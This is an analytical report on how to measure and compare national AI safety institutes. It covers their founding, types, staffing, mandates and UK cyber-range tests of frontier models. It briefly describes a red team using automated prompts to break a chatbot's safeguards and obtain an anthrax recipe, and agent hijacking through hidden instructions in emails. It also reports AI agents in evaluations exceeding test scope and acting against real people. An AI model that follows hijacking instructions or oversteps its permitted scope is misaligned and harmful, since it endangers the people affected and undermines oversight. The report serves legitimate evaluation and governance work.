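# Measuring and comparing the capacity of national AI safety institutes

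## National AI safety institutes and the question of comparison

An AI safety institute is a state-backed body that tests advanced AI models and researches the risks they pose. The first two, in the United Kingdom and the United States, date from November 2023, and about a dozen governments now have one or something close to it. Some are officially a "center" or an "office", but people in the field call them all institutes. They differ greatly in what they can do, but it is hard to establish how much they differ or whether any two are comparable. The most visible numbers (budget, headcount, reports published) are poor guides to whether an institute could find a dangerous ability in a new model before its public release.

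*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) identified four features that the institutes of the UK, the US and Japan shared. They were part of government, did technical work, concentrated on the safety of advanced AI rather than on AI policy in general, and had no power to regulate. They did research, helped to write standards, and acted as a go-between for governments and industry. Evaluation was central to this work. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests.

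### One evaluation from start to finish

In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US company Anthropic. The hardest part was a "cyber range" called The Last Ones, a simulated company network that the model had to break into and take over. The institute estimates that its 32 steps would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete them all, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts.

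AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* acknowledged the limits of that result. The range had no defenders, and a model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the test could not show whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network. Ranges of this kind would also soon stop distinguishing the best models from one another. The next risk to measure was therefore whether a model could break into a network that somebody had tried to secure.

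The institute spent five months building a range for this question, called Zero Energy. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the security firm SpecterOps helped build it and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defense agency, reviewed the design. The designers had planted a weak path for the model to find in earlier ranges, but they planted none in Zero Energy. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to see whether a model could find and exploit a way in by itself.

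The institute then needed a model to test, and it cannot compel a company to provide one. From 10 to 13 November 2026, it had access to a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, from the US company OpenAI. The model's cyber safeguards were switched off because testers cannot measure how well a model can hack if it refuses to try. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which describes the model's abilities and risks, came out on 17 November. Evaluating a model before its developer releases it is called pre-deployment testing, and in this case it took place a few days before release. The institute could not be sure of getting access. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) had covered reports that both companies would keep new models from it.

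The testers ran GPT-6.2 Astra on the range 12 times, because a model that succeeds once may fail on the next try. It succeeded every time. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes. The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never completed the range. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that his staff had expected the range to last much longer.

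Some features of the setup made the test easier for the models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that the results do not describe the public versions, which have safeguards on. The network also had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than the designers intended. The result is therefore better evidence of how much models had improved since April than of what would happen to a real company with an active security team.

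The institute then shared its findings with two audiences. One was the developer, OpenAI, which had already rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical", the top level on its own scale of cyber risk. Constantin reports that the institute's results supported the rating. The institute has also reported problems to OpenAI. OpenAI says that on 3 August 2026 the institute told it that AI agents in a cyber evaluation had gone beyond the scope of the test. Two of the 19 such events involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another company's models.

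The government's position became public in December, when NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) told organizations that the progress of AI models had changed their risks. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reported that the agency was urging them to revisit their risk assessments. The process involves little beyond this kind of advice, and the institute has no power to delay a release.

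Zero Energy measured ability, so the safeguards were off. To test the safeguards themselves, an institute uses red teaming, in which experts try to get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four members of the UK institute's red team asking a chatbot how to make anthrax. It refused, but they then used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually produced a list of equipment and a recipe. The same team got through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The team passes its findings to the companies, which try to fix the faults and report back.

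### How the institutes began

*The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024) recounts that until late 2023, governments mostly learned about the risks of new models from briefings by the companies that made them. The UK moved first, announcing a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 to concentrate the government's work on the most advanced models. It renamed this the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, when then prime minister Rishi Sunak hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The New York Times traces the idea to a meeting that year at which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Sunak how fast their systems were improving.

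Companies at the Bletchley summit committed to independent testing of their latest models, which gave the new body a role. The US announced its own institute the same month. Japan followed in February 2024, and the European Union opened its AI Office, which unlike the others is also a regulator. Singapore gave the role to an existing university center. In May 2024, at a second summit in Seoul, ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent to form an international network of institutes.

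The UK and US bodies have since changed their names. The other names below date from when each body began or took on the role, and some may have changed.

| Country or bloc | Name | Founded | Host organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute (AISI) | November 2023 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| United States | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | November 2023 | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Department of Commerce |
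| Japan | AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency |
| European Union | AI Office | Early 2024 | European Commission |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre, acting as the AI Safety Institute | Took on the role in May 2024 | Nanyang Technological University |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada |
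| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute |
| France | National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI (INESIA) | January 2025 | General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, with the Directorate General for Enterprise |
| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute | January 2025 | IndiaAI Mission, Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology |
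| Australia | AI Safety Institute | Announced November 2025, opened 2026 | Department of Industry, Science and Resources |

It is unclear whether China has a national AI safety institute. The New York Times counts it among the countries with a similar institute, but in 2024 Araujo and colleagues found little government involvement in the Chinese AI Safety Network. The China AI Safety and Development Association, formed in 2025, is also a group of existing organizations rather than a single testing body.

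### Why anyone compares them

Funding is one reason to compare institutes. A government that promises to set up an institute, or to fund one properly, usually has an existing one in mind, most often the British one. Jade Leung, the UK institute's chief technology officer, traveled to Australia in 2025 to meet government leaders, and Australia opened its own body the next year. If a minister says that a new institute will be comparable to the UK's, the claim is meaningful only if it specifies a task, such as being able within two years to test an unreleased model for hacking ability to the standard of Zero Energy. Matching the UK institute's budget would not be enough. Zero Energy took five months of specialist work, a cyber agency able to review the design, and a developer willing to share an unreleased model with its safeguards off. A government can pay for the specialist work, but the other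 two requirements depend on the state's other institutions and on whether a foreign company is willing to cooperate.

Institutes also compare themselves so they can divide work. Mohanty and Bharadwaj list sharing testing resources and exchanging findings among the purposes of the international network. Here "comparable" can have a narrower meaning, which is that each partner does its share well enough that the others don't need to repeat it. Overall size hardly matters for this, so a small institute that is strong in biology, or in testing models in a language the others lack, could be a full partner to a much larger one.

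The UK and US institutes have shown that the arrangement can give governments a usable assessment before a model's planned download date. On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model, Kimi K3, and planned to let anyone download it by 27 July. The two institutes tested its hacking ability together and published a single result on 23 July (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the most capable US models. On a set of 41 real software flaws, it never gained full control of the target, while the leading models did so about 20 times. The institutes called the assessment preliminary, and the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run.

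The most demanding reason to compare institutes is reliance, where one institute or government acts on another's results without repeating the test. This already happens. When Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026, the UK institute was the only government body outside the US with access for safety testing, so any other government that wanted an independent view had to rely on the UK institute's. For this purpose, two institutes are comparable if they would reach the same conclusion about the same model.

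An institute's test results depend on details of method that don't appear in its budget or organization chart. AISI found that Mythos Preview kept improving on its cyber ranges as the testers let it process more text, up to their limit of 100 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). An institute that stopped at 10 million would have reported weaker performance. Results also depend on the version of the model and the state of its safeguards.

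Chance also affects the results. If the attempts are independent, 3 successes in 10 are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. A second institute could get 1 or 5 successes in 10 without really contradicting the first. Twelve successes in 12 attempts give a narrower range, about 74% or higher.

In practice, an institute can meet one of these standards without meeting another. It may be an excellent partner on one kind of risk but be far from able to do everything the UK institute does. It may also run very reliable tests but too few to justify its cost. Anyone who calls two institutes comparable therefore has to specify the purpose of the comparison.

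### Capacity, inputs and outputs

All three purposes require a judgment about capacity, meaning what an institute can do with its money, people, access and equipment, as distinct from what it has published. Nobody can observe capacity directly. An input measure counts resources such as money, staff and computing power. An output measure counts or grades what the institute produces, such as completed tests, published reports, or faults that developers fixed because of a finding.

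Two hypothetical institutes, Northland and Southland, each have 50 technical staff, the same budget and the same computing power. Developers give Northland their models before release, and it completes ten evaluations in a year. Southland has no such agreements, so it can test only models that are already public. It also spends eight months of the year building a cyber range, so it completes only three evaluations. Their inputs are equal, but Northland's output is more than three times Southland's. However, Southland can reuse its range for the next model, and if one developer agrees to give it early access, the gap may close within months.

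Eastland has 15 staff. It downloads public models, runs them through tests that other people wrote, and publishes ten reports a year, as many as Northland publishes with more than three times the staff. But Eastland could not have built Northland's tests, and it would be of little use if a developer offered it an unreleased model. Grading the reports for difficulty, rather than counting them, would show some of this difference, but not all of it, because an outsider can grade only what an institute publishes.

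The UK institute (AISI) keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies, according to The New York Times, so its public output understates its work by an unknown amount. It had been testing models for about two years before it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public analysis of the trends it had seen. Output can also stop for reasons that have little to do with resources. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after AI agents in one of its tests took action against real people in the summer of 2026. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported only at the start of October that most testing could resume. Someone who counted those evaluations in September would have found the institute doing almost nothing on its most dangerous subject, although it ran Zero Energy two months later.

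## Types of institute and what can be compared between them

Unlike the imaginary institutes Northland, Southland and Eastland, many real institutes don't employ their own testers. Some mostly coordinate the work of other agencies, one pays university researchers, and one belongs to a regulator. Any figure for an institute's staff or output therefore depends on which people and work the analyst counts as part of the institute, and no single rule for deciding this suits every kind of institute.

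### The first wave, two years on

In October 2024, when seven jurisdictions had an institute or something similar, Araujo and colleagues called the British, American and Japanese bodies the "first wave" because the process that led to the Bletchley summit had heavily influenced all three. The three shared formal features such as a safety mandate and a lack of regulatory powers, and the researchers also described them as small and free of complicated procedures.

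The other four bodies fitted less well. The EU AI Office dated from the same period, but it regulated the whole European AI market. Singapore had given an existing center a new role, but there was little public information on whether its work had changed. Canada's plans looked similar to those of the first wave but had produced nothing public. The French government put more weight on innovation, which the three researchers thought might be the start of a second wave.

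Parts of the 2024 typology are now out of date. Its French body was an AI evaluation center that the national testing laboratory LNE and the computer science institute Inria had agreed to set up, as LNE's *AI* (2024) announced. The government has since launched INESIA, which includes both of them and two more agencies. South Korea, India and Australia have joined the list of countries with institutes. In 2024 only the UK had published substantial evaluation work, but the US center now publishes test results too, such as the joint assessment of Kimi K3.

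Japan is a harder case for the typology because its institute had the right formal features from the start but did a different job. Araujo and colleagues noticed this, and placed the UK and US "upstream", where institutes build tests, and Japan "downstream", where an institute uses what others have built. Japan's institute had said that it would do no research and development. In *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (April 2026), a draft plan for strengthening the institute, Japan's Cabinet Office concluded that the institute still lacked the people and equipment to build evaluation tools or evaluate models itself.

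The Japanese body also has a complex bureaucracy. J-AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) calls it a "virtual organization" whose many member bodies have different rules for handling information, and whose layers of governance make it difficult to respond quickly. The first-wave label therefore covers both an institute that tests unreleased models and one that still could not test any models two years after it opened.

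Two other typologies sort the same bodies differently. The Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, from September 2024, separated institutes built from scratch (the UK, US and Japan) from repurposed ones (the EU and Singapore). It suggested that new bodies would be faster and more flexible, but noted that Singapore's repurposed one had already red-teamed an advanced model. Japan's Cabinet Office sorts by national strategy. In its scheme, the UK and US build testing ability inside government, the EU and France work through law and market rules, and Singapore, Canada and South Korea rely on open-source tools and the research community. This is a sensible way to choose a strategy, and the Cabinet Office wants Japan to borrow from all three. It is less helpful for measurement because it groups France's INESIA, which coordinates four technical agencies,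 with the EU's office, which enforces a law.

### Sorting institutes by who does the work

Institutes can be sorted into seven types by who does their testing and research, which is the most useful thing to know about an institute when measuring its capacity. Some types have only one member.

| Type | Bodies | Informative measures | Misleading measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house laboratory | UK | Technical staff, computing power, difficulty of completed tests | Total budget, where it includes grants to others |
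| Unit of a standards agency | US | The unit's own staff and tests, use of its guidelines | Size of the parent agency or of its industry consortium |
| Coordinating secretariat | Japan, France | Partner staff assigned to shared projects | Headcount of the secretariat, or of whole partner agencies |
| Body hosted by a university or research institute | Singapore, South Korea | Safety researchers, tools that others reuse | Size of the host, grants for wider purposes |
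| Funder of outside research | Canada | Research that the grants produced | Headcount |
| Unit of a regulator | EU | Staff and tests of the safety unit | Staff of the whole regulator |
| Network of existing organizations | India, China | Projects that exist because of the network | Number of members, their combined output |

The UK institute is the simplest to measure because most of the people who design and run its tests work for it. But some British capacity is elsewhere, including at the security firm and the cyber agency that helped with Zero Energy. Araujo and colleagues also point to Safeguarded AI, a separate program at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which has its own technical experts in AI safety. The institute also funds research. In July 2025, it and its Canadian counterpart announced the Alignment Project, a fund for work on keeping AI systems in line with human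 values. If both governments count the whole fund, the money appears twice in an international comparison.

The US center is hard to separate from its parent agency, NIST, which writes standards and measures things for the whole economy. Most NIST staff don't work on advanced AI, so counting them all would overstate the center's capacity. Counting the companies in the center's industry consortium would overstate it too. Japan's Cabinet Office lists joint research with more than 200 companies among the center's roles, but the center can't assign those companies' engineers to test a model. Counting only the center, however, can leave out relevant work elsewhere in NIST. In 2024, a separate NIST program, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI, also planned to evaluate AI models. The center's work on guidelines needs its own measure, because its value depends on whether companies and other agencies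 follow them, which a count of tests wouldn't show.

#### Secretariats

Japan's institute has a secretariat inside IPA, a government information technology agency. A council led by the Cabinet Office sets government policy for the institute, and a steering committee chaired by the executive director handles its projects. Five partner organizations, including IPA and the research institute RIKEN, supply much of the expertise. The executive director, Akiko Murakami, is also the group chief data officer of an insurance company.

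J-AISI (2024) listed ten participating government bodies in June 2024, and J-AISI (2026) listed thirteen in July 2026, after the ministries for health, agriculture, and land and transport had joined. (The institute gives the later total as twelve because it counts two offices of the Cabinet Secretariat as one.) The new ministries may help the institute write guidance for hospitals or farms, but they don't bring a laboratory, so an input measure that counted participating bodies would show 30% growth with no new ability to test models.

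Output is also hard to count because an institute can release work that other organisations did. According to the Cabinet Office, the National Institute of Informatics built a dataset for making Japanese-language models safer, and Japan gave it to other countries under the name of its safety institute, J-AISI. J-AISI also paid NEC and other companies to develop a tool that automatically checks for harmful outputs, then published it under its own name. J-AISI's annual report says the institute developed what appears to be the same tool, released as open-source software in September 2025.

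Commissioning work is a secretariat's proper role, but it makes a ratio of output to staff meaningless. The published work comes from a wide range of partners and contractors, while the headcount covers only the small secretariat. The ratio would make Japan's institute look far more productive than the UK's, when the difference lies mostly in who is on the payroll.

Japan may not stay in this category. In December 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told ministers to aim for a body of about 200 people, similar in size to Britain's. Under the Cabinet Office's roadmap, which runs to fiscal year 2028, the institute is to build a testing environment and then run evaluations in it. By July 2026 the secretariat's organization chart included an evaluation and research team. If the plan works, the number of the secretariat's own staff will become a much better measure of capacity than it is now, and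 a chart of headcount over time will reflect both growth and a change in what headcount measures.

#### Hosts, funders and a regulator

Singapore's university-based Digital Trust Centre works on testing and evaluation, safe model design, and showing where AI-generated content came from, according to the Centre for Future Generations. Its original grant dates from 2022, two years before it became the safety institute, so the grant is a poor guide to what Singapore spends on the role. Counting only the university centre would also leave out related work by other Singaporean bodies. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, runs a red-teaming challenge that J-AISI has joined, and the AI Verify Foundation works on testing tools.

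South Korea's institute is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a large state laboratory whose engineers mostly work on other things. A hosted institute can benefit from borrowing its host's specialists and equipment, but a comparison should count only what it actually borrows. One way to judge such an institute from outside is by whether other institutes use its methods. J-AISI notes that Singapore provides evaluation tools for language models with international standards in mind. Adoption of those tools elsewhere would be better evidence of capacity than the number of papers Singapore's center publishes.

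Canada's institute funds research through CIFAR, an organization that supports scientists at universities and other institutions, so its own headcount is a poor measure of how much research it supports. Speed is a more serious limitation of this arrangement. The UK and US institutes published their assessment of Kimi K3 a week after its release, and researchers on a grant of a year or more can't usually drop their projects to do that. A funder could contribute a lot to the science of evaluation while having almost no capacity for urgent tests, and a single score for "research capacity" would not show the difference.

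The EU AI Office provoked the sharpest disagreement about types. The Centre for Future Generations argued that it was not an AI safety institute. The European Commission had designed it around the EU's AI Act and only later gave it an institute's duties. More than 104 days after its launch, it still had no chief scientist and no head for its AI safety unit. The UK institute's predecessor, by comparison, had published a progress report after 81 days and hired well-known researchers. The think tank suggested that the office focus on enforcement and leave safety research to a new institution.

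The hiring comparison is now weak evidence because it describes the office's first few months, but the point about the office's design is less dated. Many of its employees draft codes, enforce rules or promote the use of AI, which doesn't help to test a model for hacking ability. The UK institute is therefore better compared with the office's safety unit. J-AISI's annual report instead lists its own staff count beside figures for "the EU AI Office" and the British and American bodies, without separating the people who test models from the rest. Staff counts also leave out the EU's legal powers over developers, an advantage that other institutes lack.

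#### Networks and bodies that are hard to place

India's institute uses a hub-and-spoke model, with a small center in the IndiaAI Mission and projects at universities and other partners. China's AI Safety Network is less clearly a state body. Araujo and colleagues could not establish whether the network had any input into the projects on its English-language website, or whether its members would have done them anyway. The same questions are a good test for India's institute and for any secretariat. If a university would have run the same project without the institute, the project counts toward the country's capacity but not the institute's.

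Australia's institute is inside a ministry, like the UK's, so it could have an in-house laboratory. But it opened only in 2026, and being inside a ministry doesn't establish who will run its tests. It is best left unclassified until it has a track record.

Kenya belongs to the international network of institutes but has no institute itself. J-AISI gives a founding date or host for the other members, but for Kenya it lists only participation in the network. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) found no dedicated AI safety institute or office in Africa. India has an institute but was not among the ten members that J-AISI listed in July 2026. Membership of the network is therefore not a reliable sign of capacity, or even of whether a country has an institute.

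### Where an institute ends: counting France

INESIA shows how much the choice of boundary matters. It has no legal personality and was created without setting up a new entity, according to Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy* and Campus France, the state agency that promotes French higher education. Its four members are LNE, Inria, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI and PEReN, a government center of expertise on regulating digital platforms.

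INESIA, France's institute, has no legal personality, so it can't employ anyone. The people who work on its projects are on other organizations' payrolls. Counting only its own employees would therefore wrongly give France a staff of zero.

The next step is to add the partners' specialists. LNE's AI evaluation department has 15 engineers and PhDs, joined at times by students and trainees, according to SCAI's *Agnes DELABORDE* (2025), a conference profile of the department's head. Including this one team raises France's total from zero to 15.

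Inria is much harder to count. A job advertisement, Inria's *From Stealthy ai Audits To Stealthy ai Attacks Missing Links* (2025), gives a workforce of 2,600, but also lists 215 project teams involving more than 3,900 scientists. The second figure is higher because most teams are shared with universities and other partners, so Inria's boundaries are also unclear. The advertised post was for a doctoral student to work on AI audits, which is close to what a safety institute does, but an outsider can't easily tell how many of the other teams do similar work.

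If two of them did, they would add 36 people, at the average of about 18 scientists per team. The table shows the result and excludes ANSSI and PEReN throughout.

| What the count includes | Staff |
|---|---|
| INESIA as a legal body | 0 |
| LNE's AI evaluation department | 15 |
| That department and two average Inria teams (hypothetical) | about 51 |
| That department and everyone Inria employs | 2,615 |

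France would have no institute on the first line, and more than ten times the staff of the UK institute, which has roughly 200, on the last. Both figures are arithmetically correct and can be supported with a source, so a government could use the higher one to look strong, and a critic could use the lower one to make it look weak.

Output figures vary just as much, depending on whose work is counted. LNE (2025) reported more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems, in language processing, image processing and robotics, over more than 15 years. Practically all of this work predates INESIA, which launched only ten days before LNE published the figure on 10 February 2025. Counting it as INESIA's would make France's institute the most productive in the world by a wide margin. Evaluating a robot or an image classifier is also a different task from testing whether a general-purpose model can take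 over a company network. The record is good evidence that LNE can run careful tests, but it can't be added to a count that includes Zero Energy.

The useful count lies somewhere between the extremes. It includes a partner's staff only if they have relevant skills and the institute can get their time when it needs them. The second condition excludes more people than one might expect. The French Senate's review of the 2026 budget lists new duties for ANSSI, including a national cybersecurity strategy and adapting to two European directives. ANSSI surely has people who could help test a model's hacking ability, but they have other work, so a count of the agency's experts would not show how many INESIA could call on.

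Japan's experience suggests that this constraint is real. The Cabinet Office found that the country's research institutes have expertise in AI safety, but that the safety institute had not become their "command post" and was merely using the results they produced. Adding the five partners' experts to its staff count would therefore overstate how much work the institute could initiate. It would also count some people twice, because the Cabinet Office's figure of 31 staff already includes people who hold concurrent posts at IPA or RIKEN.

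A secretariat's staff size should therefore be given as a range. The lower end is the number of people assigned to the institute's work, whoever pays them, and the upper end adds specialists whom the partners have agreed to release if asked. For France, even the lower end is unknown, because the 15 people at LNE evaluate AI in general and not only for INESIA. The range should not include partners' total headcounts.

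### Comparing within a type or across governments

One response to these difficulties is to compare an institute only with others of its type. The main argument for this is that the numbers then measure the same thing. If two in-house laboratories have different test results, an analyst can look for the cause in their staff, computing power or access to models. If a laboratory is compared with a secretariat, the difference in form could also explain the results, and the secretariat will look weak on staff however capable its partners are. Comparing within a type also suits management questions, such as what a test costs or how quickly a new institute can hire.

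The weakness of comparing institutes only within their own type is that there are too few of them. There are about a dozen bodies across seven types, and neither the UK institute nor the EU AI Office has another of its type to be compared with. A strict rule would therefore forbid the comparison that governments most want to make, which is with the UK. A minister could also use the rule to excuse a weak institute from comparison with stronger ones by turning it into a "coordinating body".

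The alternative is to compare functions across a whole government. A minister who needs to know whether a new model can break into a power company's systems does not need to know which agency employs the testers. Governments also divide the same work differently. J-AISI's annual report says that the UK has brought policy and technical decisions together in one ministry, the US divides the work among the State Department, the Commerce Department and NIST, and in Japan the Cabinet Office and ministries direct the institute. Comparing only the named bodies therefore favors countries that concentrate the work in one body.

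But a whole-government count is much harder to do well. Security agencies publish little about their AI testing, so the count will be least reliable for the most dangerous capabilities. It is also easy to count people who could do a task as if they were already doing it. Fifty specialists in five agencies are also less able to start a test at short notice than fifty in one laboratory, because they may have different employers, computer systems and rules about who can see a confidential model. J-AISI reports difficulties of this kind.

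On balance, the functional approach is better for judging capacity, provided that the analyst takes one function at a time and sets a deadline. A laboratory, a secretariat and a regulator can all answer the question "Can this government test an unreleased model's hacking ability within two weeks?" Only people and equipment available within the two weeks would count, which would remove most of the inflation in the French example. The type of institute is still worth recording, because it helps explain the answer and shows what would have to change to improve it.

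Japan's AI safety institute would get very different results on different functions. It has published guides to red teaming, data quality and responding to AI incidents, and its staff hold posts in the committees that prepare Japan's positions on international AI standards. It would compare well with much larger institutes on this work. But in April 2026 it would have failed at testing an unreleased model for hacking ability. The Japanese government as a whole might have passed, depending on what its cybersecurity office and defense ministry could do, but the Cabinet Office's assessment covers only the institute.

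## Changes of mandate and loss of independence

A government can change an institute's work without changing its staff, budget or place in government. The institute's figures from before and after the change then measure different things, even if each figure is accurate. Suppose 40 of the 50 technical staff at Northland, the imaginary institute, test models for dangerous abilities. The government then asks Northland to help companies adopt AI as well, and pays for ten more people. A year later, 30 of the 60 staff test for dangerous abilities and the other 30 work on adoption. Headcount has risen by 20%, but the number of staff testing for dangerous abilities has fallen by a quarter. An outsider who didn't know about the new instruction would probably blame the managers for that fall.

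An analyst can correct for this by multiplying each year's staff or budget by the share that goes to the task in question. But outsiders seldom have a breakdown of staff time, so they often have to rely on the date and content of each change of mandate. The UK and US governments both changed their institutes' mandates in the first half of 2025 and removed "safety" from the institutes' names, but the changes had little else in common.

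### The UK's new name and old core

Peter Kyle, then the UK's science secretary, announced the AI Security Institute's new name on 14 February 2025 and explained it in a letter to a parliamentary committee chair ten days later. Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech, which other programs in his department would deal with. He also set up a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, and told the institute to take a leading role in testing open and closed models from any country.

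Much of the institute's earlier remit survived the renaming. Kyle said the government still had to consider risks from the models themselves, as well as from people who misuse them, and the institute kept its partnerships with the defense ministry's laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre. Zero Energy would have fitted its remit under either name. The renaming is therefore a minor problem for comparisons of the institute's cyber testing in 2024 and 2026, but a larger one for comparisons of total staff, which may include people who worked on bias before the change and on crime after it.

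A change of mandate also affects comparisons between countries. An institute whose remit includes bias will look stronger in that area than the British institute, which no longer covers it. The work still matters in the UK. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) described serious risks to equality from AI systems and found that no single body coordinates AI regulation.

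The AI Security Institute's new name also does not describe its work well, some of which is not about security in the narrow sense. In May 2026 it published a report on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee, and in June it published a benchmark that measures whether AI systems disclose their identity when users ask.

### New leaders and a letter to the prime minister

Ilott was the institute's director and Leung its chief technology officer when they reviewed its work in *Our First Year*, on its first anniversary. The leadership has since changed. By September 2026 Henry de Zoete was director, and by the end of November he shared that title with Nate Burnikell. The government has changed too. Andy Burnham became prime minister in July, and there is now a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, although the institute's website still placed it in the old science department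 at the end of November. No law would stop the new leaders from changing the institute's remit, though they may not do so.

On 29 November, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they said they remained highly uncertain about this. They also wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence that this was speeding up development. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the institute also warned that current safety methods had "significant limitations".

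Burnham read part of the letter aloud to a committee of MPs the next day, and his office published it that afternoon. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he used the letter to introduce four principles for international talks: human control, transparency about risks, independent verification of developers' claims, and using AI for good.

The letter is weak evidence of independence. Officials put an alarming judgment in writing and the prime minister let the public see it, but Burnham had already decided to put AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's G20 presidency, and the warning supported what he wanted to say. A harder test would be whether the institute was free to publish a finding that embarrassed the government, such as a report that the safeguards on a chatbot ministers had just bought for the civil service were easy to defeat.

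The institute has long been close to the head of government. When the institute published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* described Jade Leung as both the prime minister's AI adviser and the institute's chief technology officer. Parliament had less contact with the institute. In September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete that a request to meet the institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

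### Whether the UK institute should have legal powers

The mandate may soon change again. Voluntary access proved weak in autumn 2026, when the institute lost early access to new models for 17 days at the White House's request. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in the UK's AI safety framework, including no legal right of access to models, no compulsory incident reporting and no power to halt a release. The MPs also noted that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action when a company's safety assessment differs from the public one.

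ControlAI, a campaign group, wants the institute to fill these gaps itself by becoming an independent regulator that could enforce safety standards. It says the government has already promised to give the institute a statutory role. Ritchie argues in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that Burnham should keep the Labour Party's 2024 promise of binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Ritchie says the promise was based on predictions about what AI might do, but models can now find serious security flaws.

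The main argument for waiting is that nobody can enforce a standard that doesn't yet exist. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* accepts that a regulator for the most advanced AI may eventually be needed, but describes safety standards and the science of AI risk as immature. It also reports a debate over whether to create the regulator soon or give ministers temporary powers first. The MPs also acknowledged a practical limit, which is that most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the US or China, outside British jurisdiction. Parliament could perhaps make testing a condition of selling a model in the UK, but that would do little about a model that anyone can download from abroad.

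These proposals would affect any measure of the institute's capacity very differently. With a right of access, its staff would do much the same work as now but depend less on companies' goodwill. Enforcement would require lawyers and inspectors, so headcount could double without the institute running any more tests, and it would begin to resemble the EU AI Office. The committee's view was that government, accountable to Parliament, must decide which risks to accept, which fits more easily with an institute that only tests.

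Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, want a different expansion, in which the institute would support the companies that check AI systems for paying customers. For instance, it could help set the requirements for firms that test models used in critical infrastructure. They say this would need a deliberate political decision to widen the mandate, and they warn against overstretching the technical staff, which could happen if the institute doesn't hire more people.

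### The US: from safety to competition

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and changed its tasks. It became industry's main contact in government for testing. It kept the job of evaluating models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It was also told to assess foreign AI systems and the state of international competition, and to guard against foreign regulation that the administration considered burdensome for American companies.

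By March 2026 the commercial and strategic tasks were the most prominent. In a briefing that month, NIST (2026) gave the center five focus areas:

- supporting the adoption of AI throughout the US economy
- shaping the international environment to favor the adoption of US AI
- tracking competition with China
- supporting the secure deployment of US AI
- protecting US AI from adversaries

Finding dangerous abilities in American models is not on the list, although secure deployment could include it.

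The list makes the change look larger than it was, because the center was still testing models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. It also chaired a taskforce on national security testing whose members included the National Security Agency and the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security. Some of its technical work also continued through the renaming. In January 2025, five months before the renaming, it published experiments on agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email. It later built a system that automatically searches for the most effective attacks, and NIST presented the system as a way to compare American models with Chinese ones.

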